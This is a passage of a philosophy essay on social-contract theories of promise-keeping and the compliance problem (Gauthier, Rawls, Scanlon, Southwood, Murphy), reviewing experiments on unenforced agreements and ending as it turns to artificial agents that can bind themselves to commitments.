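The reply is less successful with the motive sceptic, who has not had this upbringing or has come to reject it on reflection. She can agree that liberal individuals have moral motives and ask why she should want them too. Gauthier can answer that she would benefit from acquiring them, but this may not remain true.

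Suppose Ruth moves from a town where half the people are constrained maximizers to one where only a quarter are. With the payoffs and detection rates from the earlier example, constraint was the better disposition in her old town. In the new one, a constrained maximizer can expect 0.35 from each encounter, while a straightforward maximizer can expect 0.37.

Ruth would still care about keeping her promises after she unpacked, so she would still have reason to keep them. Taking a pill that made her a straightforward maximizer would gain her about 0.02 per encounter, but she would refuse it if she valued keeping her promises more than that.

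However, the contractarian argument for being the sort of person she is would no longer apply. If she had children in the new town, and constrained maximizers were likely to remain scarce there, she could not tell them that becoming like her would benefit them. She might still bring them up to be honest because she thinks honesty is right, which would be admirable, but she could not defend her choice to a sceptic by appealing to the children's interests. Gauthier also has to assume that people lose the disposition to cheat once they become disposed to cooperate, which many critics have doubted.

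### Reasons inside a practice

Another possible reply is that self-interest explains why we have the practice of promising, but not why anyone should keep a particular promise. John Rawls used a similar distinction in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) to defend utilitarianism. If a batter asks for a fourth strike because allowing it this time would be best on the whole, he seems to be joking. There may be good reasons to change the rules of baseball, but a batter can't appeal to them during the game. Similarly, once Ruth has promised Tom that she will post the application, her reason to post it is her promise, not her own interests.

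The best contractarian answer to the complaint about the missing duty is that the rules of promising can themselves give Tom a right to have Ruth post his application as she promised, the power to release her, and a claim to an apology if she fails. Self-interested people would have reason to want such rules, because if nobody in particular had a claim to performance, it would be less clear who should complain about a breach or who could cancel a promise that had become pointless.

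Hobbes already thought of covenants in this way. He says that an unjust act injures the person with whom the covenant was made. If a servant disobeys his master's order to give money to a stranger, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant injures the master, because he promised to obey the master and promised the stranger nothing. Ruth likewise injures Tom but not the café owner.

Some interpreters go further and hold that Hobbes's covenants create obligations of their own. People make covenants for purely self-interested reasons, but the resulting obligations can require them to act against their own interests. Abizadeh's book contrasts Hobbes's laws of nature, which are about a person's own good, with obligations that people take on by contract and for which they are accountable to others. If this reading is correct, Hobbes did not think breaking a covenant was merely imprudent.

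Arvan, in *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan*, argues that Hobbes was not entitled to this view, because he starts with a plausible instrumental theory of reasons, then tries to defend moral reasons that are not instrumental, and so fails by his own standards. Similarly, the rules of baseball determine whether a batter is out, but they don't give him a reason to care about the rules if he can cheat without the umpire noticing. The sensible knave could admit that he has wronged Tom according to the rules of promising, much as he might admit to having been rude. So the practice can explain what Ruth owes Tom, but not why she should keep her promise.

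This reply has the advantage that a single burdensome promise isn't a counterexample to it. The practice may benefit Ruth over her life even though posting Tom's application doesn't. The case is harder if the practice stops benefiting her altogether. Suppose she promised to post the application, but on Friday she learns that she will leave for a remote island the next day and will never need anyone's trust again.

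A contractarian could say that her duty to Tom has lapsed, but this is hard to believe when he has already given her the envelope. The contractarian could instead say that the duty survives because she took it on while the practice was still useful to her. This is much more plausible, but it means that her duty no longer depends on her interests, and the contractarian needs to explain what it does depend on.

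If Tom had watered her garden all summer in return for the favour, Gauthier's later test for keeping commitments would require her to post the application before she left. But the sceptic can raise the same objection to the test as in the merchant's case.

### Valuing people for what they provide

Jean Hampton doubted that people who value one another only for what they provide could motivate themselves to be moral. If she was right, the two main objections to contractarianism are connected.

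In the shipowners' last year together, the second owner will buy his share of the oil only if he puts enough value on keeping faith with his partner. But if he values her only as a source of oil, he has everything he wants from her once she has bought her share, and it is hard to see why he would value keeping faith with her at all. If he cared about her, or thought he owed her something, he would still have a reason to comply. So the most promising solution to the compliance problem may need the concern for others that Southwood says contractarians leave out.

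Hampton's claim is about human psychology, and it is probably too strong for closely monitored dealings. The diamond traders in Antwerp may keep their word for the sake of their business even if they dislike one another. Her claim is much more plausible for secret breaches and last dealings, where people gain nothing further by keeping their word. People often become fond of those they first dealt with for money, which may be how Gauthier expects liberal individuals to develop. Hampton could accept this, since she doubts only that people could become moral without any natural inclination to morality. Most people probably have some inclination of this kind, but contractarians can't assume it when arguing with a sceptic who says she has none.

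Hampton still agreed with Gauthier that moral and political norms must appeal to each person's interests, because this limits how far people can be exploited and how much they have to sacrifice. Suppose that Tom never does anything for Ruth, but asks her to post a letter for him every day and tells her that a good neighbour wouldn't complain. Ruth can reasonably ask what she gets out of the arrangement. Here self-interest only gives her grounds for rejecting unfair demands. It doesn't have to be her reason for being moral, and she can appeal to it even if she would never consider breaking a promise to Tom.

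## Contracts that begin from moral reasons

Rawls, Scanlon and Southwood give the parties a moral or deliberative reason to care about the terms, instead of resting morality on self-interest. A person's reason for agreeing to a rule is then, more or less, also her reason for keeping it. If this works, it answers both the compliance problem and the normativity objection. But each of them has to explain where the reason comes from and who has it.

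### Rawls on strict compliance

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, lets the parties behind the veil of ignorance assume strict compliance, meaning that nearly everyone will follow whatever principles they choose. He can do this because he describes the parties as "capable, I shall assume, of a sense of justice", which is a settled desire to do one's part in fair arrangements, and each party knows that the others have it too. A contractarian can't assume strict compliance, because the Foole disputes it. Rawls's parties can compare principles by asking how life would go if people followed them, and leave punishment and civil disobedience for later.

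The parties' agreement is final, so they must still choose only principles that they could honour in good faith wherever they ended up. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. In the earlier example, Harsanyi's parties preferred 110 units for A and 30 for B over 75 for A and 55 for B. If they chose the first division, B would have to give up 25 units so that A could have another 35. She might do this gladly if she were devoted to A, but Rawls thinks the parties shouldn't count on so much devotion. A also gives something up under the second division, so the argument assumes that a loss is harder to accept for someone who has less, which is probably true of most people.

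### Acquiring a sense of justice

Rawls assumes strict compliance when choosing the principles, then asks whether people who grew up under them would want to comply. The original choice is provisional, which keeps the argument from being circular. If a society with these principles failed to produce people with a strong enough sense of justice, the parties would have to reconsider. Rawls calls one conception of justice more stable than another if it tends to produce a stronger desire to act justly, one that more often outweighs the temptation to cheat.

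Rawls describes three stages of moral development, which he calls the moralities of authority, association and principles. At each stage, people respond in kind to what others have done for them. A child whose parents plainly love her comes to love and trust them, and feels guilty when she lets them down. Later she joins teams, schools and trades, and becomes attached to the other members as she sees them doing their share. Finally she realizes that just institutions have benefited her and the people she cares about, and comes to want to uphold those institutions even when the benefits go to strangers.

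Rawls therefore treats compliance as a question about moral psychology. Buchanan expects the founders' children to feel less bound by the contract than the founders did, while Rawls expects them to feel more bound, provided that the institutions are just and people know it. Both predictions are empirical. The proviso matters because if B lived on 30 units so that A could have 110, she might comply out of fear or because she misunderstood her position, but she would have little to be grateful for.

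This also gives Rawls an answer to Hampton's dilemma, since people who have acquired a sense of justice no longer have quite the motives that made them fight. He regards Hobbes's sovereign as a way to stabilize cooperation that would otherwise collapse, and thinks mutual trust can stabilize it too. He keeps some penalties, mainly to reassure people that others will do their part. An honest shipowner may be willing to buy oil but hold back because he suspects the others won't.

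Someone with a sense of justice does her share because it would be unfair to live off other people's efforts, which is a much better kind of reason than those Southwood criticized. But Rawls explicitly asks only whether a sense of justice is good for people who already have one, not whether an egoist would do well to become just. He thinks it usually is good for them, partly because the same capacities make friendship and trust possible. When it isn't, he says only that "their nature is their misfortune". The sensible knave, who may be a loyal friend and cheat only strangers, could accept that description.

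### Principles no one could reasonably reject

Rawls's principles are for the basic institutions of a society, while Scanlon applies the idea of a contract to individual conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by every set of general rules of conduct that no one could reasonably reject. Unlike people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the people in Scanlon's contract know who they are, but they want principles that others with the same aim couldn't reasonably reject.

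Suikkanen's *Contractualism* applies the test to whether Ruth may go to the beach instead of posting Tom's application, as she promised to do. We compare a principle that permits people to break promises when something more pleasant comes up with one that forbids it. We ask what life would be like for people in each position if everyone adopted each principle, find the strongest personal objection to each, and reject the principle that faces the stronger objection. Under the permissive principle, people in Tom's position could never rely on an assurance. Under the stricter principle, people in Ruth's position would miss some afternoons at the beach, but they could have avoided this by not promising. The objection to the permissive principle is stronger, so Ruth acts wrongly if she goes to the beach.

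Two restrictions apply to the objections. Tom can't object that the permissive principle allows wrongful acts, since the test is supposed to explain wrongness. He also can't add other people's burdens to his own.

The test also helps with exceptions. Suppose Ruth misses the post because she stops to save a drowning swimmer. Scanlon argues in his 2025 paper that someone in the swimmer's position could reasonably reject a principle that made promises binding even then. But people who rely on promises could reject a principle that released Ruth whenever a third party would gain slightly more than Tom would lose, because assurances would be worthless. Between these extremes, people have to judge how serious the third party's need must be, and Scanlon doesn't think a formula can settle that in advance.

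### Why care about justifiability?

Suikkanen distinguishes several reasons for following such principles. One is that breaking them harms people, as when Tom loses his chance at the job. Another, which he takes from James Lenman, is that people who follow them earn trust and the benefits of cooperation. This second reason is the contractarian one again, and it does not apply when a breach is secret.

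Scanlon's distinctive reason is the value of what he calls mutual recognition. If Ruth acts only on principles that Tom couldn't reasonably reject, she treats him as someone whose objections count. Philippa Foot had noted that a victim can suffer both from the harm and from knowing that others dismissed a sound objection to it.

Secrecy doesn't weaken this reason as it does the others. Scanlon imagines discovering that a close friend, Joe, laughed at cruel jokes about him at a party. He uses the case to explain blame, but it also bears on compliance, because Joe was already a worse friend before anyone found out. Similarly, the merchant who keeps the dead seller's money can't justify this to the heirs, even though they don't know about the debt. For anyone who values standing in this relation to other people, Scanlon has a better answer to the secret breach than any contractarian does.

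R. Jay Wallace has objected that the relation of mutual recognition is too abstract to explain why morality should come first when it conflicts with the needs of a friend or a child. Scanlon replies that friendship depends on this relation. A friend who was willing to steal a stranger's kidney for you would be alarming, because he would apparently leave you your own kidneys only as long as he liked you. This is a good reply about friendship, but it shows only that the two values are connected, which doesn't establish that recognition must win every conflict.

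The test also protects people whom contractarians leave out. The woman in the earlier example who could neither help nor harm A and B had no claim in Gauthier's bargain, but she can reasonably reject principles that ignore her. Infants and animals can't assess principles. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon restricts his theory to rational beings and says that the suffering of other creatures gives us moral reasons of a different sort, which he doesn't claim to explain.

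### Is the test circular or redundant?

Critics have argued that Scanlon's test for wrongness is redundant. If people may reject a principle because it permits wrongful acts, we must already know which acts are wrong to apply the test, and so we don't need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, which is that wrongness isn't something that happens to a person, so nobody can offer it as a personal objection. Instead, we work out what is wrong by comparing the objections people do have.

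The reply is harder to defend in cases of unfairness. Suppose a lawn will survive if 90 percent of people keep off it, and a rule lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone outside the minority would still have to keep off the grass if the rule excluded everybody. Her objection is that the rule treats race as a reason for privilege. Contractualists say she is describing how the rule treats her, not yet judging it unfair. But it is hard to explain what is wrong with using race this way without relying on some idea of fairness.

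Southwood's version of the charge, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes it, is that Scanlon has the explanation backwards. On Southwood's view, the immorality of torture explains why we can reasonably reject a principle permitting it, rather than the reverse. Scanlon can answer that the victim's reason for rejecting the principle is the agony, and that agony isn't a moral notion. The reasonable-rejection test adds that another person inflicts the agony without being able to justify this to the victim.

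In the 2025 paper, Scanlon also denies that "reasonable" is a covertly moral term. He uses it to mean only what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. A man who refuses to believe clear evidence is unreasonable in this sense, but he needn't be immoral. Scanlon admits that two moral assumptions remain, since the test takes everyone's personal reasons into account and gives similar reasons equal importance. He thinks these would make his account fatally circular only if he said that we should care about the test because other people are morally entitled to such treatment. He says instead that we should care because this is an appealing way to live with them.

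Scanlon concedes more when he returns to his best-known example. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to free him is to interrupt, for 15 minutes, a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon used to argue that we should free Jones because the viewers' objections can't be added up. He now thinks that different people's reasons can add up, but only if they are relevant, and that a moment's enjoyment isn't relevant when someone is in such pain. He grants that whether a reason is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question", which weakens the claim to explain morality in other terms.

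He also acknowledges that the explanation may be less certain than what it explains. Most of us are sure that a man may keep an organ that would give a stranger more years of life than it gives him. We are much less sure how to weigh people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their own organs against their reasons for wanting to be able to demand someone else's.

The test still helps in thinking about the drowning swimmer and similar exceptions, but these concessions make it less useful against a sceptic, who would have to accept several judgments about what counts before she could apply it.

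### Southwood's deliberators

Southwood thinks he can find a deeper foundation. His deliberative contractualism holds that morality is the common code we would agree to live by if we were perfectly deliberatively rational. A deliberatively rational person follows the norms that people presuppose when they reason together. She is sincere, shares what she knows, listens, offers arguments and aims for consensus. She also examines her own commitments and tries to make them consistent.

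The deliberators bring their actual beliefs and concerns with them. Ruth could say she wants to be free to break promises on sunny days, but she would have to give Tom an argument for this and take his answer seriously. If she merely held out for better terms, as she might in Gauthier's bargain, she would be deliberating badly.

Southwood argues that anyone who deliberates with others already treats them as having the authority to question her and hold her to account. He calls this relation deliberative citizenship, and it gives him a natural explanation of why Tom may insist that Ruth keep her promise, whereas a friend could only advise her to see a dentist.

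In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kevin Vallier makes the objection mentioned earlier, that Ruth may rationally put another role first, such as being a daughter. He also objects that the deliberators may not settle on a single code, because even careful, well-informed people weigh values and interpret evidence differently, and reach different conclusions depending on what they considered first. Southwood expects full information and good deliberation to reveal that people fundamentally agree about morality, but Vallier thinks Rawls and Gaus have given strong reasons to doubt this.

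The result could depend on procedure. For example, Ruth, Tom and the café owner might all prefer any of three codes to none. The strict code makes promises binding without exception, the flexible code releases people in emergencies, and the lenient code releases anyone who gives a day's notice.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Strict | Flexible | Lenient |
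| **Tom** | Flexible | Lenient | Strict |
| **Café owner** | Lenient | Strict | Flexible |

If they vote instead of seeking consensus, the outcome depends on the order of the votes, because two of the three prefer strict to flexible, two prefer flexible to lenient, and two prefer lenient to strict. If they begin with strict against flexible, strict wins and then loses to lenient. If they begin with flexible against lenient, flexible wins and then loses to strict. If Southwood says that any of the codes would do, someone has to live by a code she thinks inferior, and he owes her an explanation of why it binds her. This is a milder form of the compliance problem, since she would at least be fair-minded.

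It is also doubtful that deliberation is a deeper starting point than Scanlon's. Southwood objects that Scanlon's account of why we should accept morality isn't fundamental enough. Scanlon replies that he can't see how to go deeper, and that Southwood's theory also rests in the end on claims about what reasons we have. Hogan argues that deliberative contractualism fails Southwood's own tests, because the deliberation already contains moral features and depends on further facts.

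The norm of sincerity illustrates the difficulty. If lying to fellow deliberators is morally wrong, the procedure already contains some of the morality that Southwood wants to derive from it. If lying only breaks the rules of deliberation, as moving a rook diagonally breaks the rules of chess, a sceptic can refuse to deliberate, or pretend to deliberate while pursuing her own interests. Vallier is more sympathetic to Southwood on this point than Hogan is, and thinks deliberative norms may have enough content of their own to avoid the circularity.

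### Legislating for people who may not comply

In *Nonlegislative Justification*, Murphy raises a problem for Scanlon and Southwood, who both assess principles partly by how things would go if people generally accepted them. Real legislators can reason like this because sanctions and habit make most people obey the law. A philosopher who devises a moral code can't enact it, so Murphy argues that she has no right to assume any particular level of acceptance. He imagines devising a better zoning code for New York and says it would be mad, however good the code was, to tell his neighbours that their legal building work is immoral because it violates his code.

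In Gauthier's example, ten people can each pay $5 to give everyone a benefit of $1. If all ten pay, each gains $5, so nobody seems to have a good objection to a rule requiring payment. But if only two others pay, someone who follows the rule gets benefits worth $3 for her $5. She needs four others to pay to break even. It is hard to see why she should be obliged to lose $2 because she would have gained $5 if everyone had paid.

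Murphy argues that writing a different rule for every level of acceptance would not be enough, because the right rule would also depend on what the people who did not accept it were doing instead. They might be following a rival code or no code at all, and nothing in the theory determines which. Some rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the code with the best consequences, assume that 90 percent of people accept that code. Murphy objects that no one can work out how to act among actual people by imagining a percentage.

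Scanlon's 2025 paper cites Murphy and makes some concession to him. Tom has reason to want Ruth not to mislead him whether or not other people are honest, so his objection to being misled doesn't depend on general acceptance. Norms about pollution or littering are different. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to violate a fair and useful practice that people already follow, but where there is no practice, a person's duty is to help establish one by saying publicly that it is needed and showing that she is willing to comply. Paying her $5 in secret would not help establish the practice.

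This seems right about littering, but Murphy would not fully accept it for promises, because he doubts that we can explain the value of assurance without appealing to the effects of general compliance. In a town where nobody kept promises, Tom would have been foolish to hand over the envelope.

Murphy would keep Scanlon's idea of justifying our conduct to the people it affects, but drop the legislation. He finds plausible the principle that someone who invites another person to rely on her must do what she can to keep him from losing by it. Ruth invited Tom to rely on her and could have refused, so her afternoon at the beach is a weak answer to his objection, however other people behave. The principle doesn't cover promises that nobody relies on, and Murphy thinks those are binding too.

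He exempts Rawls from the criticism because Rawls offers principles to people who design constitutions and laws, and these people can expect a high level of compliance with what they enact. That expectation also makes Rawls's assumption of strict compliance less extravagant than it first appears.

### Losing the sceptic

All three theories can imply that the merchant should pay the heirs. If he has a sense of justice, he will want to. If he values being able to justify himself to other people, he has a reason to pay whether or not they find out. If he regards the heirs as fellow deliberators, he should recognize their authority to demand the money. None of these reasons is about his own profit, so the theories largely avoid the normativity objection.

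The sceptic will ask what happens if the merchant is none of these things. Rawls says only that such a person's nature is his misfortune. Scanlon can say that the merchant has reason to care about the heirs' objections whether or not he does care. That may well be true, but it is not a premise the merchant already accepts. Gauthier's last reply to the Foole has much the same problem.

Contractarians will object that these theories assume what they needed to prove. Contractualists can reply that the proof the sceptic wanted, which started from her own advantage, would have given her the wrong kind of reason. Both complaints have some force, because the more a theory explains about what Ruth owes Tom, the less of it a purely self-interested person has to accept.

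Failing to persuade someone who cares only about herself does little to weaken contractualism as an account of why decent people should keep their promises. The failure is more serious if such people hold the power, like the man who takes 60 units by robbing his neighbour and sees no reason to accept 50. People who do have a sense of justice still need protection from him and some assurance about one another. A contractualist can therefore support the fines and public registers of debt that contractarians recommend, as long as she doesn't mistake them for the reason the debt is owed.

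## Experiments on keeping unenforced agreements

How much protection honest people need depends partly on how many others would break an agreement if they could do so safely. Experimenters have studied this by letting people agree on terms and then giving them the chance to earn more by breaking them. Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone (2011) trace the idea to Gauthier's distinction between entering an agreement and complying with it.

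### Covenants with and without a sword

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) with groups that shared a resource each member could overuse.

Suppose four boats share a fishing ground, and each day at sea earns a boat 40 − *T* more than a day's work ashore, where *T* is the total number of days the four spend at sea. Their combined gain is greatest when *T* is 20. If each fishes for 5 days, each gains 5 × 20 = 100. But if three keep to 5 days and the fourth fishes for 12, the fourth gains 12 × 13 = 156 and the others get only 65 each. If each boat fishes for the number of days that earns it the most, given what the others do, all four fish for 8 days and gain 64 each. If *T* exceeds 40, every boat that fishes earns less than it would have ashore.

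In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) describes experiments in which subjects divided tokens between a shared resource and an activity with a fixed return. Groups that could neither talk nor punish one another achieved 37 percent of the maximum gain when each member had 10 tokens. When each had 25, they achieved −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better to leave the resource alone.

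In the 1992 experiments, some groups could talk once, some could talk repeatedly, some could not talk but could repeatedly penalize one another, and some had one discussion followed by opportunities to penalize. No outside authority enforced anything. Talking repeatedly helped a great deal. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) reports that groups with small endowments quickly reached nearly 100 percent of the best possible gain, while groups with large endowments, whose members could take more, reached about 60 percent. Hobbes's claim that agreements fail without an outside enforcer was therefore wrong about these groups, though less so about those with large endowments.

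Later work also favours talk over punishment. Researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom, ran a similar experiment in a computer-simulated environment, reported in 2010 under the headline *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Vanberg cites many experiments in which exchanging promises greatly increased cooperation, along with David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of studies from 1958 to 1992.

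It is harder to tell why talk works. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible explanations: talk may lead people to identify with the group, understand the game better, find out who is cooperative, commit themselves to one another, or create norms. If talk mainly helps people understand the game, their agreement may have little to do with their restraint. If it helps them find out who is cooperative, it supports Gauthier's idea that people can partly detect one another's dispositions.

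The subjects also made a series of decisions together, so some may have kept the agreement only to stop the others from abandoning it. An experiment with a single anonymous choice removes that motive.

### Agreeing before knowing one's role

In the Exclusion Game, three active players and one passive player share 60 tokens, worth €0.50 each. Each active player separately takes 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the passive player gets the rest. If the active players all take 15, everyone gets €7.50. If they all take 20, they get €10 each and the passive player gets nothing. An active player's payoff depends only on what he takes, so a purely self-interested player takes 20 whatever he expects the others to do.

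Lorenzo Sacconi and Marco Faillo used this game in *Conformity, reciprocity and the sense of justice* (2010). Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi then ran it with 332 students in Milan and Trento in *The social contract in the lab* (2015). Some groups just played the game. Others first voted anonymously on a rule, without knowing which member would be the passive player. They had ten attempts to agree unanimously, and the rule they chose was not binding.

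All 69 groups that voted reached agreement, and 63 chose equal shares. Groups had little reason not to agree, because a group that failed to do so would have left with only the €3 show-up fee, and the agreement was not binding.

Active players gave up tokens by keeping the rule. Without a vote, 74 percent of them took 20 tokens and fewer than 5 percent took 15. Among those who had voted and stayed in the same group, 37 percent took 20 and 46 percent took 15. On these figures, the passive player could expect about 2 tokens without an agreement and about 8 with one.

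The passive player is in much the same position as the woman in an earlier example who could neither help nor harm her neighbours. An agreement behind a veil of ignorance gave him some protection, even after the others learned that they did not need him. But he got only about half of what he was due under the usual rule, because about half of the active players broke the rule they had just accepted, for a gain of at most €2.50.

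### The importance of who agreed

The experimenters also moved one active player from each group to another group after the vote. In one version, only the newcomer knew which rule the other group had chosen; in the other, both sides knew. Compliance was 39 percent in the first version and 44 percent in the second, compared with about half when groups stayed together.

With samples of 66, 87 and 54 active players, these differences are small enough that, on a simple comparison of percentages, they could easily be due to chance. Faillo and colleagues rely on a statistical model in which moving people makes them less likely to expect compliance, and people who expect less compliance comply less themselves. They conclude that people need to have taken part in the same agreement, not just accepted the same rule.

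If this interpretation is right, it poses a difficulty for theories of hypothetical agreement. A person who learns what imagined people would accept is in a worse position than the newcomers, who had at least voted for the rule. She may have excellent reasons to follow the rule, but she can't count on the motive that an actual agreement seems to create.

### Expecting others to comply

*Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* reports that in the 2010 experiment, too, the people who kept the rule were the ones who expected others to keep it. Sacconi and his colleagues explain this with a model that he developed with Gianluca Grimalda and that draws on Rawls's sense of justice. Leaving out some detail, a person's utility in the model is

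*V* = *U* + *λ*(1 + *f*)(1 + *g*).

*U* is her material payoff, and *λ* is how much she cares about keeping a fair agreement. The term *f* describes her own choice, and *g* describes what she expects of the others. Both run from 0 for full conformity to −1 for none.

Suppose the group has agreed on equal shares and taking 20 tokens counts as not conforming at all. Keeping the rule then costs an active player €2.50 and gives her a benefit worth *λ*(1 + *g*). She keeps the rule if *λ* is above 2.50 when she expects full conformity, or above 5 when she expects the others to conform halfway. If she expects no conformity, she takes 20 however much she cares about fair agreements.

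A person whose *λ* is greater than 0 resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer. But Gauthier tries to show that a self-interested person has reason to become like this, while the model simply assumes a positive *λ*.

Faillo and colleagues asked subjects what they thought the others would do and what they thought the others considered right. When the two answers differed, subjects' choices tended to match what they thought the others would do. So telling people that their neighbours approve of honesty may achieve little if they can see their neighbours cheating.

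Subjects' choices could also have shaped their expectations, because they reported those expectations after choosing. Someone who has just taken 20 tokens may find it comforting, or simply reasonable, to suppose others did the same. Faillo and colleagues found no sign of this in their statistical model, but a stronger test would change people's expectations independently of the agreement.

### Guilt about disappointing someone

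Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, also explain compliance by expectations, but of a different kind. They think people feel guilty when they give someone less than she expected. A promise raises her expectations, so the promiser would feel guiltier about breaking it.

"Promises and Partnership" (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, run in sessions of 24 to 36 people who earned $16 each on average. Player A can end the game at once, leaving both players with $5, or she can trust player B. If she trusts him, B can either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays her $12 unless it comes up 1.

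A may get nothing even if B rolls, so B can break a promise without her knowing. The die hides a breach, as the post office did for Ruth. The players meet only once, so B also has no future dealings with A to protect.

Let *τ* be B's estimate of the probability A assigned to his rolling, and *γ* his sensitivity to guilt. The roll is worth $10 on average to A, so B thinks he disappoints her by 10*τ* if he keeps the $14. Keeping it is then worth 14 − 10*γτ* to him, and he rolls when that is less than the 10 he gets by rolling, which means *γτ* must be above 0.4. If he thinks A gave him an even chance of rolling, he rolls if *γ* is above 0.8. If he thinks she was 80 percent confident, a *γ* above 0.5 is enough.

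Letting B send a message raised the share of B's who rolled from 44 to 67 percent. In another version, where A and B got $7 each if A declined to trust B, it rose from 25 to 49 percent. Messages from A to B made no significant difference, so people were not simply responding to friendly contact.

Across both versions, 79 percent of the B's who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could send a message but made no promise. Some of this gap must arise because B's who already meant to roll were more willing to promise. The comparison between games with and without messages is better evidence, because the B's did not choose which game they played.

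As guilt aversion predicts, B's who rolled thought A's had expected more of them. In the first version with messages from B, they guessed on average that A's put the chance of rolling at 73 percent, while B's who kept the money guessed 45 percent. But someone who intends to roll may assume that A can tell, in which case his intention explains his guess. Also, B's who promised gave guesses only about 8 percentage points higher than those who didn't, even though their rates of rolling differed by 46 points.

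### The promise itself

Vanberg found a way to separate promises from the expectations they create. In his experiment in Jena, 192 students each played eight rounds, with a different partner each time. In each round, the partners exchanged short messages, and then the computer chose one of them to make B's decision, with the same payoffs in euros. Most students promised to roll if chosen.

Vanberg then switched the recipients in half the pairs. Only the person deciding knew about the switch, and he could read the messages his new recipient had exchanged with someone else. He therefore knew that a recipient who had received a promise would still expect it to be kept. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, he should have been about as likely to roll for her as for a recipient he had made a promise to.

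He was much less likely to do so. The table gives the percentage who rolled:

| | Same partner | New partner, who had a promise from someone else | New partner, who had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had promised to roll** | 73 | 54 | 52 |
| **Had not promised** | 52 | 54 | 56 |

People who had made a promise thought that recipients had similar expectations whether the promise was their own or someone else's (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). They put the expectations of a new recipient whom nobody had promised anything at 0.62, but rolled for her almost as often as for a new recipient who had someone else's promise. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word.

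Switching partners also paired the subject with a stranger instead of someone they had chatted with, so friendliness might explain part of the difference. The bottom row suggests it doesn't explain much, since people who had chatted without promising rolled only 52 percent of the time for the same partner. But that figure comes from just 75 decisions, and people who decline to promise may be unusual in other ways.

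Vanberg's result is strong evidence against the claim that promises work mainly by raising expectations. It doesn't refute guilt aversion in general, because people who thought the recipient expected more were still more likely to roll. Later experimenters have found some support for each explanation, and the dispute continues.

The pattern fits the idea that a promise creates a duty to a particular person, as Ruth's promise did to Tom. The newcomers in Faillo and colleagues' study may be a similar case, since they had accepted the same rule as their new groups but had never agreed on it with them.

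Vanberg suggests that his findings support a "behavioral contractarianism", in which people's sense of their rights and obligations directly affects how they see a situation. The name is a little misleading in a discussion of Hobbes and Gauthier, because their sceptic says she lacks this motive.

### Can people recognize a false promise?

Charness and Dufwenberg's figures also bear on translucency, although they did not design the experiment to test it. Of the 48 B's who promised to roll, 38 kept their word and 10 did not. A's trusted 30 of the 38 honest ones and 8 of the 10 dishonest ones, or about four-fifths of each. The sample is small, but A's showed no sign of being able to tell a sincere written promise from a false one.

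Promises still gave A's some evidence, because B's who made them were more likely to roll. Among all the B's who could send messages, A's trusted 69 percent of those who rolled and 46 percent of those who didn't, a ratio of 1.5. In the lighthouse example, Gauthier's corresponding ratio had to exceed 2 even when everyone else was a constrained maximizer.

The games differ, and an A who declines to trust B isn't making quite the judgment that Gauthier describes. People who can watch each other's faces, or ask around about each other, would probably do better than strangers reading a note. But when people have only a written promise to go on, a deceiver may do as well as an honest person.

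### What the sceptic can learn from this

The die can hide a broken promise, as Glaucon's ring would, though to a lesser degree, and most of Vanberg's subjects did not use it to break one. Charness and Dufwenberg's subjects might still have worried about what the experimenters would think, but the results are similar when experimenters can't connect choices with names. On a small scale, Glaucon's prediction that everyone would cheat unseen seems to be false.

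Of those who had promised, 73 percent gave up €4 for the person they had promised, but about 54 percent would do so even for someone they had promised nothing. The promise itself therefore made the difference for only about one person in five. The other 27 percent broke their promises, and nothing in the experiment shows that they reasoned badly. If they wanted the €4 and felt no attachment to their word, breaking it was instrumentally rational. In Grimalda and Sacconi's model, their *λ* is 0 or close to it, and they have no reason to want a higher one.

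The fact that some people kept their promises doesn't show that it is rational to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Binmore and Gauthier disagree about this, and the experiments can't settle who is right, because both can accept the percentages of people who kept their promises. The results do help a contractarian who assumes, as Hampton thought necessary, that most people already have some attachment to fair dealing.

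The small stakes also limit what these experiments can show about a case like the merchant's. Vanberg measured how many students would give up €4 to keep a promise to a stranger, not how many would give up €400 or a fortune. Some of those who kept their word may have done so because it cost them little. The students were also young (the active players in Milan and Trento were 21 on average), and they dealt with one another for about an hour in a laboratory, where people may take more care to behave well.

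Ostrom also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, where people have much more to lose. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, crude systems of mud, rock and sticks supported higher crop yields than modern ones run by national agencies. Many local groups have also managed forests and fisheries without central direction. But these groups tend to admit permanent local residents with a long-term stake in the resource, and they prefer rules that are easy to monitor and enforce. If a farmer takes too much water, his neighbours will probably know, and he will meet them again.

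## Artificial agents that can commit themselves

The Nepalese farmers keep to their water rules partly because their neighbours can watch them. Watching would matter less if a farmer could show his neighbours in advance exactly how he would behave. People can't do this, but the designer of an artificial agent (a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) can sometimes come close. She can write down how the agent will treat its partners, let them read this, and give up the power to change it. Such an agent might escape the compliance problem, because nothing could change its conduct between making an agreement and carrying it out.

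### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

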